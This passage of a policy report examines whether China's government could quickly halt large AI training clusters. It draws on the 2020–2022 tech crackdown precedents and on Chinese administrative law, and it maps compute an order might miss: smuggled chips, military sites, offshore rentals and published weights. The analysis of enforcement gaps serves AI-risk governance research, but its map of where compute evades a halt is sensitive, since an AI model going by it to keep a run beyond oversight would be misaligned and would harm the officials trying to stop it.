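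Shi (2020) reported in *Postponed Ant Group IPO a legal decision by Shanghai bourse* that China's securities regulator called the postponement a lawful decision by the exchange. The exchange did have a rule to cite, but it was applying that rule to a change that other regulators had just made, so the legal basis and the decision to stop Ant came from the same officials.

### Interim measures and formal decisions

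At 7.19 on a Friday evening, the CAC's review office posted a notice barring Didi from registering new users while it reviewed the company, to keep risks from spreading. The notice, two sentences long in the translation in DigiChina's *CAC Announces ‘Cybersecurity Review’ of Ride-Hailing Giant Didi, Just After Its IPO* (2021), did not accuse Didi of breaking any law. On Sunday the CAC told app stores to remove Didi's main app, citing illegal data collection but giving no details. Five days later it ordered the removal of 25 more Didi apps, including those that drivers used.

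The review should have taken 45 days unless it ran into complications, but it took more than a year. The CAC then fined Didi 8.026 billion yuan ($1.2 billion). The ban on new users continued for almost six months after the fine, until 16 January 2023, according to Caixin's *Didi Gets Green Light to Sign Up New Users* (2023). The ban had taken effect in one evening as a temporary measure, and it lasted 563 days. A similar notice requiring an AI company to idle its chips "during the review" could last longer than ten consecutive eight-week training runs before anyone published a decision.

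The Alibaba case shows how long an ordinary procedure takes without interim measures. The market regulator raided the company in December, sent it formal objections on 6 April and fined it four days later. The fine followed the objections so quickly because Alibaba waived its right to comment or have a hearing, as the legal publisher Wolters Kluwer noted. The fine of 18.2 billion yuan was 4 percent of the company's 2019 sales in China, according to CMS's *SAMR Imposed Record Fine on Alibaba for Abuse of Dominant Position* (2021). The regulator also ordered Alibaba to stop tying merchants to its sites and to confirm its compliance for three years, according to the law firm Slaughter and May.

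### What stopped and what kept running

Ant lost its share sale, but its payment app, Alipay, kept working. Alibaba had to change its terms for merchants, but its shops stayed open. Customers who had already installed Didi's app could still use it to book rides (DiDi, 2021).

Didi kept most of its business. Its market share fell from 90 percent before the restrictions to 70 percent between March and August 2022, Caixin reported. In December 2022, after 17 months outside the app stores, it handled 368 million orders, more than five times as many as its rivals T3 and Meituan combined, according to estimates in the South China Morning Post. An AI cloud barred from taking new customers would probably keep at least as much of its business, since its existing customers could rent more chips.

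Tutoring is the exception, because the state ordered companies to give up their main business. The July 2021 document required companies that taught school subjects to children in the nine years of compulsory education to become non-profit. It also banned these classes on weekends and holidays, when most of them took place. By February 2022 the education ministry was reporting that the number of companies teaching these subjects in classrooms had fallen by more than 90 percent. Some tutors kept working privately, much as some cryptocurrency miners kept mining after the mining shutdown.

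The order to close the tutoring industry came from the top of the Party and government, so regulators did not have to build a case against each company. Closing it still took about half a year, even though the industry needed little more than classrooms and teachers. The government deliberately allowed much of that time because companies had to refund parents and dismiss staff. There is no comparable reason to shut down an AI cluster slowly.

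### MIIT and Alibaba Cloud

The case closest to cloud infrastructure led to the mildest sanction. On 24 November 2021 an Alibaba Cloud engineer reported a severe flaw in Log4j to the American foundation that maintains it. Log4j is a free program for recording what software does. Developers had built it into millions of systems, and the flaw let attackers run their own code on them. A Chinese rule in force since September required companies to report such flaws to the authorities within two days.

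MIIT learned of the flaw from another organisation on 9 December, according to Global Times' *Alibaba Cloud suspended from security platform for failing to report software glitch* (2021). The Chinese government later told an American panel investigating the flaw that Alibaba had notified the ministry on 13 December. Nine days after Alibaba's notification, the Chinese press reported that MIIT had suspended Alibaba Cloud for six months as a partner in a platform for sharing information about security threats.

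Membership of the platform is a form of official recognition for companies that are good at finding threats, according to *Apache Log4j bug* in the South China Morning Post, which Alibaba owns. Bloomberg's *Alibaba Admits It Was Slow to Report Software Bug After Beijing Rebuke* noted that the suspension applied only to this membership, so the company's servers and customers were unaffected. The day after the news broke, Alibaba Cloud admitted that it had shared the information too slowly and promised to improve its reporting. An analyst quoted by Global Times thought that some business partners might move to Tencent or Huawei.

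MIIT also controls the company's licence, but evidently saw no need to threaten that over a late report. The case shows that the ministry can discipline the country's largest cloud provider and quickly get a public admission of fault. It is very weak evidence about whether MIIT could make the provider stop its machines.

The suspension suggests how little outsiders might learn about a halt order. MIIT did not publicly announce it. The US Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the December 2021 Log4j Event* (2022) found no official explanation of any sanction. The board asked the Chinese government directly, but the reply did not answer the question.

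### Unlimited discretion or a cycle

One reading of the crackdown is that Beijing can do almost anything to a company that displeases it. Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group, writing in DigiChina's *Forum* (2022), said that the Didi case had increased fears of the state's sweeping power over companies that do not conform. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) did not mention Didi's New York listing when it announced the fine, though most observers regard the listing as the trigger for the case. The CAC kept some of its findings secret on national security grounds.

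The legal details support this reading. The cybersecurity review rules of 2020 dealt mainly with equipment and services that operators of critical infrastructure buy, and had little to do with the shares of Didi, a ride-hailing company. The government extended the rules to foreign listings only after using them against Didi. Mingli Shi, another contributor to the forum, argued that the CAC had calculated the fine under the Personal Information Protection Law, which took effect four months after the review began. She also pointed out that this law gives the CAC a coordinating role and leaves enforcement to other departments. Jamie Horsley of Yale Law School contrasted the CAC's short announcement with the detailed decision the market regulator published on Alibaba.

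Angela Zhang, a law professor now at the University of Southern California, accepts that Chinese regulators face few constraints once they act, but she thinks the harder question is when they act. Zhang (2022), in *Agility Over Stability*, describes a recurring sequence:

1. The top leaders want an industry to grow, so regulators leave it alone and companies lobby to keep it that way.
2. Problems build up. Censorship mutes public complaints, and regulators have little reason to pass on bad news, so the leaders learn about the problems late.
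3. A crisis gets the leaders' attention, and they mobilise every agency at once.
4. Officials eager to show results go too far, because no strong court restrains them.

Her later book, *High Wire* (2024), adds a last stage in which the leaders see the economic damage and ease off. In a review of the book, Yan (2025) summarises its argument that the crackdown ended abruptly after 18 months.

Zhang writes that by March 2022 Chinese technology companies had lost $2 trillion in market value from their peak in early 2021, and the shares of Alibaba, Meituan and Didi had fallen by more than half. Regulation was one cause, but investors were also worried about Covid lockdowns and American rules that might force Chinese companies off US exchanges. Officials nevertheless changed course. When Didi regained the right to register users, CNN's He described the decision in *China allows Didi to resume signing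 up new users* as part of a loosening meant to revive growth.

Both readings imply that a determined leadership could issue an order quickly, but they differ on whether the order would come in time and how long it would last. Zhang's account fits the record better on both points. The CAC dated Didi's violations to June 2015, six years before the first restriction. It is hard to see why Beijing would have waited so long if it had unlimited discretion and good information. Officials would have less time to respond to a dangerous training run, which might produce no public complaints.

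Zhang's model explains a delay followed by a crackdown more easily than it predicts when the crackdown will come. In her 2025 review of the book, Yukyung Yeo of Kyung Hee University asks what would end the current leniency towards AI. She doubts that it will last as long as Zhang suggests, because Xi Jinping links cybersecurity so closely with national security. The leadership has been discussing emergency response for AI since at least 2025, so it may be less likely to be taken by surprise this time.

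### From apps to AI clusters

The crackdown is good evidence that Beijing can restrict a very large company within days of deciding to. Using it to predict a halt of AI compute requires several more assumptions.

One assumption is that someone other than the target can carry out the order. The exchange stopped Ant's listing and the app stores removed Didi's apps, so neither measure depended on the target's cooperation. Cloud providers could similarly cut off an AI developer that rents its chips. If the developer has its own data center, officials would have to rely on its engineers or the grid company. Yan recalls from research more than a decade ago that police who wanted immediate control of an online company's office would unplug its broadband, but a training run would continue without a broadband connection.

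A halt order would also have to end work already in progress. The fast orders of 2020 and 2021 mostly blocked things that had not happened yet, such as a share sale, a new registration or a download. Those are easier to stop because nobody has to shut down a service that customers are using.

The comparison is also weak because these companies expected to stay in business, which gave them a reason to obey. Alibaba gave up its right to a hearing, and Didi spent 18 months making changes in the hope of returning to the app stores. An AI company told to pause for a month would have the same reason to cooperate, but one that expected never to restart would have less to lose by stalling. Its executives could still face personal penalties, since the CAC fined Didi's chairman and president 1 million yuan each.

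Didi also complied less fully than it appeared to. In the official statement translated by Webster (2022) in *Chinese Authorities Announce $1.2B Fine in DiDi Case, Describe ‘Despicable’ Data Abuses*, the CAC accused the company of pretending to comply and evading supervision. It said the violations had continued until the day of the fine, more than a year after the review began. The accusation is plausible, even though the CAC had an interest in making Didi look bad and withheld some of its evidence. Anyone could check whether the app was in a store, but only inspectors could see how Didi handled its data. It is similarly hard to see from outside whether a company has idled its chips, unless officials monitor its electricity use.

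AI's status as a state priority does not guarantee it protection from a similar crackdown. Regulators treated online platforms leniently for years because the leadership wanted companies that could rival American ones, but they still cracked down on the platforms in 2020. Beijing has also intervened against AI companies. It forced the AI start-up Manus to undo its sale to Meta and has barred some leading researchers from leaving the country, according to Sinica Podcast's *The Platform State*, a 2026 interview with Zhang and the management scholar Alex Yang.

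Those two interventions kept AI talent and technology in China, whereas a halt would reduce what the country could do with them. The leadership would need a much stronger reason to order a halt, especially if American companies were still training models. It would also face pressure to lift the order as soon as the losses became visible. Stopping one company's cluster for a few months would cost far less than the 2020–2022 crackdown did, but an industry-wide halt could become too expensive well before 18 months.

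## Computing capacity that an order might not reach

If Beijing ordered every Chinese company to shut down its large AI clusters, some computing would continue even if the ministries, carriers and grid companies all cooperated. Officials might not know about certain machines, the military runs its own, and a local government might quietly let a project it had paid for keep running. Chinese companies also rent chips in other countries, where Beijing has no inspectors and no control over the electricity.

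### Restricted chips and incomplete records

The state's best monitoring platform covers only about three-fifths of the country's AI compute, and companies have little reason to register data centers they run for their own use. The state may still know about a large unmonitored cluster, because its owner has normally been through an energy review and the grid company measures its electricity use.

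Owners have more reason to keep quiet if they hold chips that the United States does not allow Nvidia to sell to China. SemiAnalysis estimates that hundreds of thousands of these chips have reached the country anyway, according to *Documents show Moonshot AI renting Nvidia B300 servers in China* (Stan, 2026). At 16-bit precision, 100,000 Nvidia Hopper chips provide about 100 EFLOPS, equivalent to 4 percent of the official mainland total for September 2026. It is unclear whether MIIT's total includes the restricted chips.

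The largest known plans to use restricted chips are for China's western deserts. Bloomberg (2025) analysed investor and tax documents and company filings, and found that Chinese companies planned to buy more than 115,000 restricted Nvidia chips for data centers there. The plans covered 39 sites, mostly in Xinjiang and Qinghai, according to Tom's Hardware's *China plans 39 AI data centers with 115,000 restricted Nvidia Hopper GPUs*. The chips would provide about 114 EFLOPS, equal to a seventh of China's official total in mid-2025.

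These were plans, and the companies may never have obtained the chips. RCR Wireless' *China aims to deploy 115,000 Nvidia AI GPUs* reported that American officials doubted China could get so many. Nvidia said smuggled products were a poor basis for a large data center, although it has an interest in playing down smuggling.

Even if every chip arrived, the desert projects would be a bigger problem for American officials enforcing export controls than for a Chinese official enforcing a halt order. Local authorities had approved the sites, and most of the capacity was planned for one state-backed compound in Xinjiang. The chips would draw about 170 megawatts, too much to hide from a grid company.

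Smaller batches of servers that pass through several intermediaries are harder to trace. In November 2026 Bloomberg described financing documents for 32 servers with Nvidia's B300 chips in Qingyang, a city in the Gansu computing hub. According to the documents, Moonshot AI, the Beijing company behind the Kimi models, had agreed in August to rent them for 432 million yuan ($64.8 million). The owner, Lingmeixin, calls itself a drone distributor on its website. It had bought the servers from a company that mainly sells alcohol, and had borrowed 200 million yuan from a Beijing bank against the servers and the rental contract.

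Moonshot disputes the documents, saying it has no business relationship with the servers' owner and took no part in the financing. Stan reported that the records no longer mentioned Moonshot after Bloomberg asked for comment.

If the documents were accurate, an order to stop all of Moonshot's computing could easily miss these servers, because nothing in the amended records connects them to the company. An order covering every AI cluster in Qingyang would probably reach them. At the usual eight chips per server, they hold 256 chips and draw about 0.4 megawatts, far below the level of about 2 megawatts at which Shanghai asks computing facilities for energy reports. An energy inspector would therefore see the data center's total consumption but might never learn about this tenant.

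American export controls may also make China's records less complete. A full Chinese register of restricted chips would be very useful to American investigators, so owners have a reason to leave their chips out and officials have a reason not to insist on listing them. Officials enforcing a halt order might find more of these chips if they promised to keep the chips' origin confidential.

### Military and security sites

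No reliable public figure exists for the computing capacity of China's armed forces and security services. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2025), a review of data centers outside the United States, warns that some countries deliberately underreport sensitive projects such as supercomputers, and that the gaps are especially large for China.

The armed forces answer to the Central Military Commission, not the State Council, so MIIT could not stop a military cluster by threatening to revoke a licence. The Cybersecurity Law also leaves the protection of military networks to the commission. Xi Jinping chairs the commission and leads the Party, so he could order civilian and military clusters to stop on the same day. He might not want to, especially if the American military was still using its own clusters.

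An exemption for the military could also shield civilian machines from the order. Suppose a cloud company uses a cluster of 10,000 chips partly for a defence contract and partly to train a commercial model. Its managers could claim that the whole cluster was exempt, and a provincial official might not have the security clearance to check. To prevent this, the order would have to name the exempt machines or require someone with clearance to inspect them.

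### Local protection

Local governments approved the desert projects and would probably have to help stop them, but they would have reasons to delay. According to *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026), a report by four experts for the Asia Society about the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai, China assesses its regional leaders on four measures: job creation, growth in business and tax revenue, innovation, and social stability. Closing an AI data center would hurt a leader's results on at least the first three.

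Some local governments are also investors. They offer AI companies office space and limited computing capacity, and both they and the central government want shares in start-ups. Many companies resist because state ownership can harm their business abroad. A city that owned part of an AI developer would lose money if it had to enforce a halt.

Local officials would probably not refuse an order openly. They could ask for an exemption, describe a cluster as essential to a hospital or a factory, let it restart once Beijing's attention moved elsewhere, or set a distant deadline, as the Sichuan city of Ya'an did for cryptocurrency miners.

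If a city were reluctant to enforce a halt, Beijing could have State Grid cut the power in most provinces, though not in western Inner Mongolia. It could also count compliance with the halt in its assessments of local governments, as it did with cryptocurrency mining. Local protection of data centers would therefore be a small problem in the first days, when scrutiny was closest, and a larger one after a few months.

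### What a halt would cost

The official total for September 2026, 2,592 EFLOPS, is equivalent to about 2.6 million Nvidia H100s. At $2 per chip per hour, renting them all would cost around $125 million a day, or less than $4 billion a month. That estimate is probably too high, because many machines stand idle and slower Chinese chips rent for less for the same nominal capacity. Either way, lost rent would not be the main loss for an economy of China's size.

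The greater harm would come from interrupting the services that share the machines. If a cloud cluster in Inner Mongolia had 6,000 chips training a model and 4,000 running finished models for a shopping site, a bank's fraud checks and a hospital's scans, idling the cluster would stop all of this work. The bank might have a backup elsewhere, but a nationwide order would idle that too.

An order could exempt the 4,000 chips and stop only the training, which would be much cheaper but harder to enforce. The operator could later move some of the training onto the exempt chips, and State Grid's meter would not show the difference. Officials would need access to the operator's software or trusted engineers on site.

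AI companies would also lose their foreign customers in a halt. Graylin and colleagues report that chatbots and general assistants earn little inside China, and that a growing share of their developers' revenue comes from abroad. A customer in Jakarta who lost access to a Chinese model could switch to an American one the same day and might not come back.

Fear of falling behind is another obstacle to a halt. An industry insider quoted in Yicai Global's *SE Asian Data Center Boom to Likely Cool as Nvidia Tightens Supply* (2026) said that Chinese internet companies will keep building data centers with slower domestic chips even after losing access to American ones, because none of the large companies dares to drop out of the AI race. The government has a similar problem, since a halt that applied only to China would give American companies a lead. China's leaders would have to believe that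 the danger was worse than falling behind.

### Does Beijing take loss of control seriously?

The Asia Society report gives conflicting views on this, although three of its contributors attended the same conference. Alvin Wang Graylin found that regulators mainly worry about information security and political content, and that loss of control is largely absent from developers' priorities. He writes that proposals about AI escaping human control are therefore unlikely to win support, and that cooperation against criminals and terrorists who misuse AI has a better chance. Developers told him they treat safety as compliance with government rules, which they already find burdensome.

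Paul Triolo was more impressed, calling Xi's conference remarks on AI safety groundbreaking. He also describes a growing network of Chinese laboratories and institutes that test advanced models. Kristy Loke, who studies China's AI governance, notes that Xi listed controllability among China's aims for AI. Xi also separated risks inside AI systems from risks outside them, which Loke compares to the Western distinction between losing control of a model and misusing one.

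Official statements have become stronger since that July conference, most clearly in TC260's September framework and the November Qiushi essay, so Graylin's judgement may already be somewhat out of date. He was also assessing which international proposals might succeed, and Beijing could reject an American proposal and still be willing to stop a dangerous cluster at home.

Saying that AI must stay controllable does not commit anyone to switching it off. The Chinese word for "controllable", 可控, is also ambiguous. In the industrial slogan 自主可控 ("independent and controllable"), it refers to technology that foreign suppliers cannot cut off, and wanting that kind of control is a reason to build more Chinese compute.

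Xi's opinion matters more than the developers', because the top leadership would decide on a national halt. The leaders would still depend on others to tell them that a model was dangerous. Triolo regards the Shanghai AI Laboratory as perhaps the country's most capable tester, but he sees little public evidence that it can legally demand access to a private company's model before release. A company could have a dangerous model for months before anyone in government tested it.

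Beijing would therefore be much more likely to order a halt after a visible accident than as a precaution, and more likely to stop one company's cluster than the whole industry.

### Chinese companies' chips abroad

Chinese AI companies rent computing abroad mainly to use chips they cannot buy at home. The most important are Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the generation after Hopper. According to Graylin and colleagues, practitioners at the conference put Huawei's chips about two generations behind the international leaders. Companies still train China's most advanced models largely on Blackwell-class hardware that they reach through partners abroad. Exceptions include a version of GLM-5.2 that Zhipu trained on Huawei chips.

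In March 2026 Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that ByteDance was working with Aolani Cloud, a Southeast Asian company, to install about 500 Blackwell systems in Malaysia. The systems would contain roughly 36,000 B200 chips and cost more than $2.5 billion. Aolani was operating only about $100 million worth of hardware at the time. ByteDance planned to use the chips for research outside China and to serve its customers worldwide.

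Nvidia said the arrangement was legal, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's ByteDance to access 36,000 Blackwell GPU cluster through Malaysia cloud operator*. At 16-bit precision, 36,000 B200 chips provide about 81 EFLOPS. That is 3 percent of the mainland total, but more than all the AI compute China Telecom owned in mid-2026.

ByteDance's plans in Thailand may be much larger. The Thai government has approved a TikTok project worth 842 billion baht ($24.8 billion) to add servers, according to Yicai Global. If ByteDance spent all of it at the Malaysian price, it could install about 350,000 B200 chips, equal to nearly a third of the mainland's AI compute. The true figure will be lower because the money must also cover other costs, such as buildings, and the project may never reach its full size.

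Moonshot's use of chips abroad is in dispute. On 22 July 2026 Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wrote on X that Moonshot had acquired servers with Nvidia's GB300 chips, another Blackwell product, and had used others in Thailand, probably to train its models. He said this broke American export rules (Stan, 2026, *White House*). He also accused Moonshot of training its new Kimi K3 model on the outputs of Anthropic's Fable. Chow (2026), in *Trump tech official accuses China's Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*, noted that Kratsios gave no evidence that K3 incorporated those outputs.

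Moonshot and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment, according to *Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3* (2026). The News International's *Why China is rejecting US claims that Moonshot AI stole Anthropic technology* (2026) reports that Moonshot had not issued a statement two days after the accusation, and that a Chinese spokesperson in Washington had called the claims unsubstantiated.

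American law banned the sale of these chips to Chinese companies but generally did not stop a foreign data center from renting the chips to them. As late as November, Moonshot was reportedly looking for Nvidia chips at small European cloud companies (Hess, 2026, *Moonshot AI reportedly seeking access to Nvidia GPUs through European neoclouds*).

### Who can stop a cluster abroad

China's licensing rules and emergency laws apply to operations in China, so Chinese officials cannot use them to enter a data center in Malaysia. Several other parties do have some power over the machines there.

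| Who | How they could stop the computing | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Beijing | Order the Chinese parent company to end its jobs | Depends on the company to obey |
| The data-center owner | End the rental or switch off the racks | Would lose the customer's money |
| The host government | Close the site or cut its electricity | Wants the investment and may see no danger |
| Washington | Threaten to withhold future chips from the owner | Has no switch for chips already delivered |

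Suppose ByteDance is training a model in Malaysia and Beijing wants it to stop. The order would go to ByteDance's headquarters in Beijing, where executives would tell the engineers with access to the cluster to end the job. The engineers could do this from anywhere with a network connection, perhaps within minutes. Cutting ByteDance's international lines first would be a mistake, because engineers in China could no longer reach the cluster to stop the job.

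Executives in Beijing would find it hard to refuse an order. Police may be able to detain most of ByteDance's top managers, its largest apps can operate only as long as the CAC tolerates them, and the Chinese government has already barred some AI researchers from leaving the country. Moonshot is in a similar position. A foreign subsidiary with its own passwords and managers abroad could delay more easily, and the parent might say privately that it had tried to carry out the order.

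The chips would also remain available after the order. Aolani could rent them to a customer in another country, so Beijing would have stopped one company's work without reducing the amount of compute in use.

Controls on exports of data and technology are a weaker tool. China requires official security assessments before companies send important data or large amounts of personal data abroad, and since 2020 it has required licences to export some recommendation algorithms. Similar controls could keep a company from moving a half-trained model from Guizhou to Malaysia after a domestic halt, but they would not affect a training run whose code and data were already in Malaysia.

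Host governments control the buildings and the electricity, and some already supervise the chips. Malaysia began requiring licensing for high-performance American chips in 2025 after smuggling cases became known, according to The Decoder. The requirement is meant to control trade, but it also gives Malaysian officials a record of some of the hardware. Southeast Asian governments have encouraged the data-center boom, so Beijing would probably have to offer evidence or a favour before one of them closed a large site.

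Owners are more likely to listen to their Chinese customer than to the Chinese government. In the first half of 2026, the Singapore operator DayOne earned 69 percent of its revenue from one customer, which Reuters presumes is ByteDance (황, 2026, *美, 중국의 해외 AI 반도체 사용 막는다…동남아 AIDC '대출 리스크' 부상*). An owner this dependent on one customer would surely switch off that customer's racks if the customer asked, but it could lose most of its business if it did so at Beijing's request and the customer objected.

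### Washington's influence

A review of public information by Richardson and colleagues offers a way to compare the two governments. It covers 775 existing and planned data-center projects in 123 countries outside the United States, worth $360 billion in total. A government can claim authority over a site because it is on the country's territory or because one of the country's own companies operates it. Richardson and colleagues examined how often a government could make the second claim.

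American companies operated 18 percent of the projects by number but 48 percent by investment value. Among projects with reported AI uses, their share by value was 56 percent. Chinese companies working outside China operated 6 percent of the projects by number and 1 percent by value, and their share of AI investment rounded to zero. In the review, every AI project with identified processors included American-designed chips.

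The paper combines its results with an outside estimate that 54 percent of the world's computing capacity is in the United States. If American operators run 48 percent of the capacity elsewhere, the American government has a possible legal claim over about 76 percent of the total. This estimate is rough because it uses investment as a stand-in for computing capacity and relies on thin data for China, where American operators are rare. The operator is unidentified for 36 percent of the investment, so the American share of projects abroad might be higher than 48 percent.

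The Chinese figure is now an even less reliable guide. The data end in the third quarter of 2024, before much of the recent building in Southeast Asia. They also record who runs a data center but not who rents it, which leaves out customers like ByteDance, through which Beijing has most of its influence abroad. ByteDance's cluster at Aolani, for example, would not count as Chinese.

Richardson and colleagues distinguish a legal claim from actual control, which depends on whether the company cooperates and whether the host government objects. In November 2026 the US government tested its control with a rule on remote access. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the rule requires a licence to supply advanced chips to any data center that provides large amounts of computing to companies headquartered in China. The threshold for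 a large amount is about 330 B200 chips, and the cluster planned for ByteDance is more than 100 times that size.

The rule took effect on 19 November. Data centers already serving Chinese companies above the threshold have until 17 February 2027 to obtain a licence, or they risk losing future chip supplies. They must also identify their end users, according to *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (Tang, 2026). The American government could thus end up with better records of Chinese companies' offshore computing than Beijing has.

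The effects were quick. In the same week, Moonshot dropped a $150 million deal for Blackwell chips in Indonesia, according to The Information's *China's Moonshot AI Scraps $150 Million Deal to Access Nvidia Chips*. An industry insider told Yicai that Nvidia had told its partners it would temporarily stop shipping servers to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand. Even before the rule, Nvidia had reportedly told cloud companies abroad to earn at least 51 percent of their revenue outside China (Udinmwen 2026, *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits*).

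It is too early to know how many existing rentals will end. Some data centers may get licences, and others may split their services to stay below the threshold, although the rule counts linked sites together. Washington also wants to keep these chips from Chinese companies, which does not require leaving them idle.

If Chinese companies lose access to the chips they use abroad, they will probably do more of their training in China on domestic hardware. This side effect could help Beijing, because Chinese officials can control that hardware by issuing an order or cutting the power.

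### Published models

A model can still run on other computers after the chips that trained it are shut down if its developer has already published its weights, the numbers the model learned during training. Moonshot published the 2.8 trillion weights of its Kimi K3 model in July 2026, so anyone can download the model and run it without Moonshot's help.

Running a model takes far less hardware than training one. At one byte per parameter, K3 takes up about 2.8 terabytes, which fits in the combined memory of two servers with eight B300 chips each. The 32 servers in Qingyang would be of little use for training a rival to K3, but they could run 16 copies of it. Small hidden clusters and rented machines abroad therefore matter more for running published models than for training new ones.

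Beijing could order Moonshot to take down the model's files and order Chinese clouds to stop offering the model. It could not recall the copies on private disks or in other countries, and users could keep modifying those copies.

The government may start to intervene before models are published. Reuters and the Financial Times reported in July that officials were considering tighter export controls on advanced AI models, including unreleased ones. Developers told Graylin and colleagues that nobody in government had pressed them to stop publishing weights. Graylin and colleagues suggest that the developers may not have known about the plan, that officials may disagree about it, or that it may be narrower than a general ban. DeepSeek still intends to publish its models.

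## Legal checks on a shutdown order in China

An operator that Beijing can order to shut down still has legal rights. Chinese law requires officials to give reasons, listen to the company and compensate it for some kinds of damage, and the company can challenge the order afterwards. These rights could delay an ordinary licensing penalty by weeks. They would offer much less protection against an emergency order, partly because a challenge does not normally suspend the order.

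The procedure required depends on the type of order. Suspending a business as punishment for a breach is a penalty, while sealing a machine room to contain a danger is a compulsory measure. Banning the use of equipment after an accident is an emergency measure, which requires the fewest formalities. Any of the three could take the same chips out of use, so officials in a hurry have a reason to prefer a category with fewer formalities.

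### Before a penalty

The NPC Standing Committee's *Administrative Penalty Law of China (2021)* covers both suspending a business and revoking its licence. Suppose Inner Mongolia's communications administration wants to suspend an operator for a serious breach:

1. It opens a case and collects evidence. If the facts remain unclear, it may not impose a penalty.
2. It tells the operator what penalty it proposes, and the facts, reasons and legal basis for it.
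3. The operator has five working days to request a hearing.
4. If the operator requests one, the agency must give seven working days' notice of the date. An official who did not investigate the case presides, and the operator can question the evidence.
5. After the hearing, a legal reviewer checks the draft decision, and in serious cases the agency's leaders decide together.

The agency normally must decide within 90 days of opening the case. An operator that waits until the last day to request a hearing can delay the penalty by at least 12 working days. That is about two and a half weeks, or nearly a third of an eight-week training run.

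The agency may not impose the penalty if it failed to give notice or refused to hear the operator's defence, unless the operator has waived its rights. An emergency does not clearly change this. One article requires agencies to punish violations of emergency measures quickly and more heavily, but it does not exempt them from giving notice or holding hearings.

An order to correct a violation is not normally a penalty, so officials can issue one without the hearing. The *Law of the People's Republic of China on Administrative Licensing* (2019) may offer another way to avoid a hearing. If inspectors find a hidden danger in important equipment that directly affects public safety, they must order the owner to stop using it. The article doesn't require a breach or a hearing. But it is part of a system of technical safety inspections, so applying it to AI chips because of what a model might do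 would be hard to justify.

### Sealing the machines

China's *Administrative Compulsion Law* (2011) governs temporary control of property to stop illegal acts or contain danger. Officials can seize equipment only if another law or regulation gives their agency that power. They must also use a milder method if it would achieve the same purpose.

Two officers normally carry out the measure after the head of their agency approves it. They must show identification, explain the reasons on the spot, hear the company's objections and keep a written record. In an urgent case, they can act first and get approval within 24 hours. If the agency head disagrees, they must lift the measure immediately.

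A seizure can last up to 30 days and be extended once by up to 30 more, for a maximum slightly longer than an eight-week training run. Time spent on technical tests does not count towards the limit, so an agency could keep a cluster sealed for longer while experts examined the model, but it would have to tell the company how long the examination would take. The agency could not use the chips during the seizure.

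These limits do not apply when officials respond to any of the four kinds of emergency in the Emergency Response Law, including an imminent one. Officials must follow the emergency legislation instead. The exemption removes some formalities but does not give officials the power to stop a training run that fits none of the four categories.

### If the operator ignores the order

MIIT faces a long wait if it relies on the courts to enforce a penalty. An agency without its own enforcement powers can normally apply to a court only after the operator's time to challenge the decision has expired, and the operator has six months to sue. An operator that neither challenged the penalty nor complied with it could complete three eight-week training runs before MIIT could apply.

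The agency must also send a written demand at least 10 days before applying. The court then has five days to accept the application and normally seven more to rule on it. If the decision appears to have no basis in fact or law, the court can take up to 30 days to rule and can refuse to enforce it.

For urgent threats to public security, the agency can ask the court for immediate enforcement. If the court's president approves, the court must act within five days of its ruling. The law sets no separate deadline for that ruling, so even this faster procedure would be too slow if the machines had to stop within hours.

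Officials would probably enforce a shutdown through a carrier or a grid company. The Administrative Compulsion Law forbids agencies to cut off electricity to people's homes to force compliance, but that ban does not cover data centers. The law also bans forced enforcement at night and on public holidays, except in urgent cases, which could include an emergency shutdown.

### Challenging an order

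An operator can ask a government body to review a shutdown order under the Administrative Reconsideration Law, whose revised version took effect in January 2024. It can also go to court under the *Administrative Procedure Law of the People's Republic of China (Amended in 2017)*, usually called the Administrative Litigation Law.

| Stage | Reconsideration | Lawsuit |
|---|---|---|
| Time to file | 60 days after learning of the order | Six months, or 15 days after a reconsideration decision |
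| Time to decide whether to accept the case | 5 working days | 7 days |
| Agency's time to reply | 10 working days | 15 days |
| Time to decide the case | 60 days, plus up to 30 if it is complicated | Six months at first instance, with extensions |
| Who decides on an MIIT order | MIIT | An intermediate court |

Reconsideration is free and covers whether an order was sensible as well as whether it was legal. Its weakness is that ministries review their own decisions. MIIT also reviews its provincial branches' decisions, so the operator in Inner Mongolia would appeal to the ministry whose branch had suspended it. If it lost, it could still sue. A company that lost a challenge to an order from MIIT itself could either sue or ask the State Council for a final ruling.

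Both routes put the burden of proof on the agency. Once the case is in court, the agency cannot collect evidence from the operator to justify its order. A judge can annul the order if the main evidence is inadequate, the agency broke the required procedure or exceeded its powers, or the result is obviously unfair.

Under both laws, an order normally remains in force during a challenge, so the chips can go idle in the meantime. There are a few exceptions. The agency can suspend its own order. A reconsideration body can suspend the order if it finds the operator's request for a suspension reasonable. A court can do so if the order would cause losses that are hard to repair and a suspension would not harm the national or public interest.

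An AI developer would struggle to meet the court's test for suspending the order. It can usually resume training from a saved copy, so its main loss is time and money, and the government would argue that restarting the chips endangered the public. A large cloud provider would have a better argument, because a judge can also suspend an order that would do major damage to the public interest. The provider could point to hospitals and banks that depend on the same machines. That argument would be weaker if the order covered only training clusters.

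The delays matter even if the operator eventually wins. An order to pause for a month would probably expire before anyone ruled on it.

### Orders that courts cannot review

Courts and reconsideration bodies cannot review state acts, such as those concerning defense and foreign affairs. The Supreme People's Court's 2018 interpretation of the Administrative Litigation Law also counts declaring a state of emergency as a state act. If Beijing agreed to a shutdown with Washington, the foreign-affairs exception could apply, although an operator might argue that MIIT's order to a particular data center was still an ordinary administrative act.

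Operators also cannot directly challenge generally binding decisions in court. If MIIT issued a notice ordering every operator with more than 10,000 AI chips to idle them, an operator could not sue over the notice. It would have to sue over a specific act against it, such as a fine for disobeying, and ask the court to review the notice in the same case. If the court found the notice unlawful, it could refuse to rely on it and send suggestions to MIIT, but it could not annul it.

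Courts do not in practice hear suits against the State Council itself, and a Communist Party decision is not an administrative act. A legal challenge is also difficult when the state, as China Telecom's owner, gives it an instruction, or when an official phones a private company with a request. The operator may have no document to challenge and would have to prove that the government gave an order at all.

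### When the state has to pay

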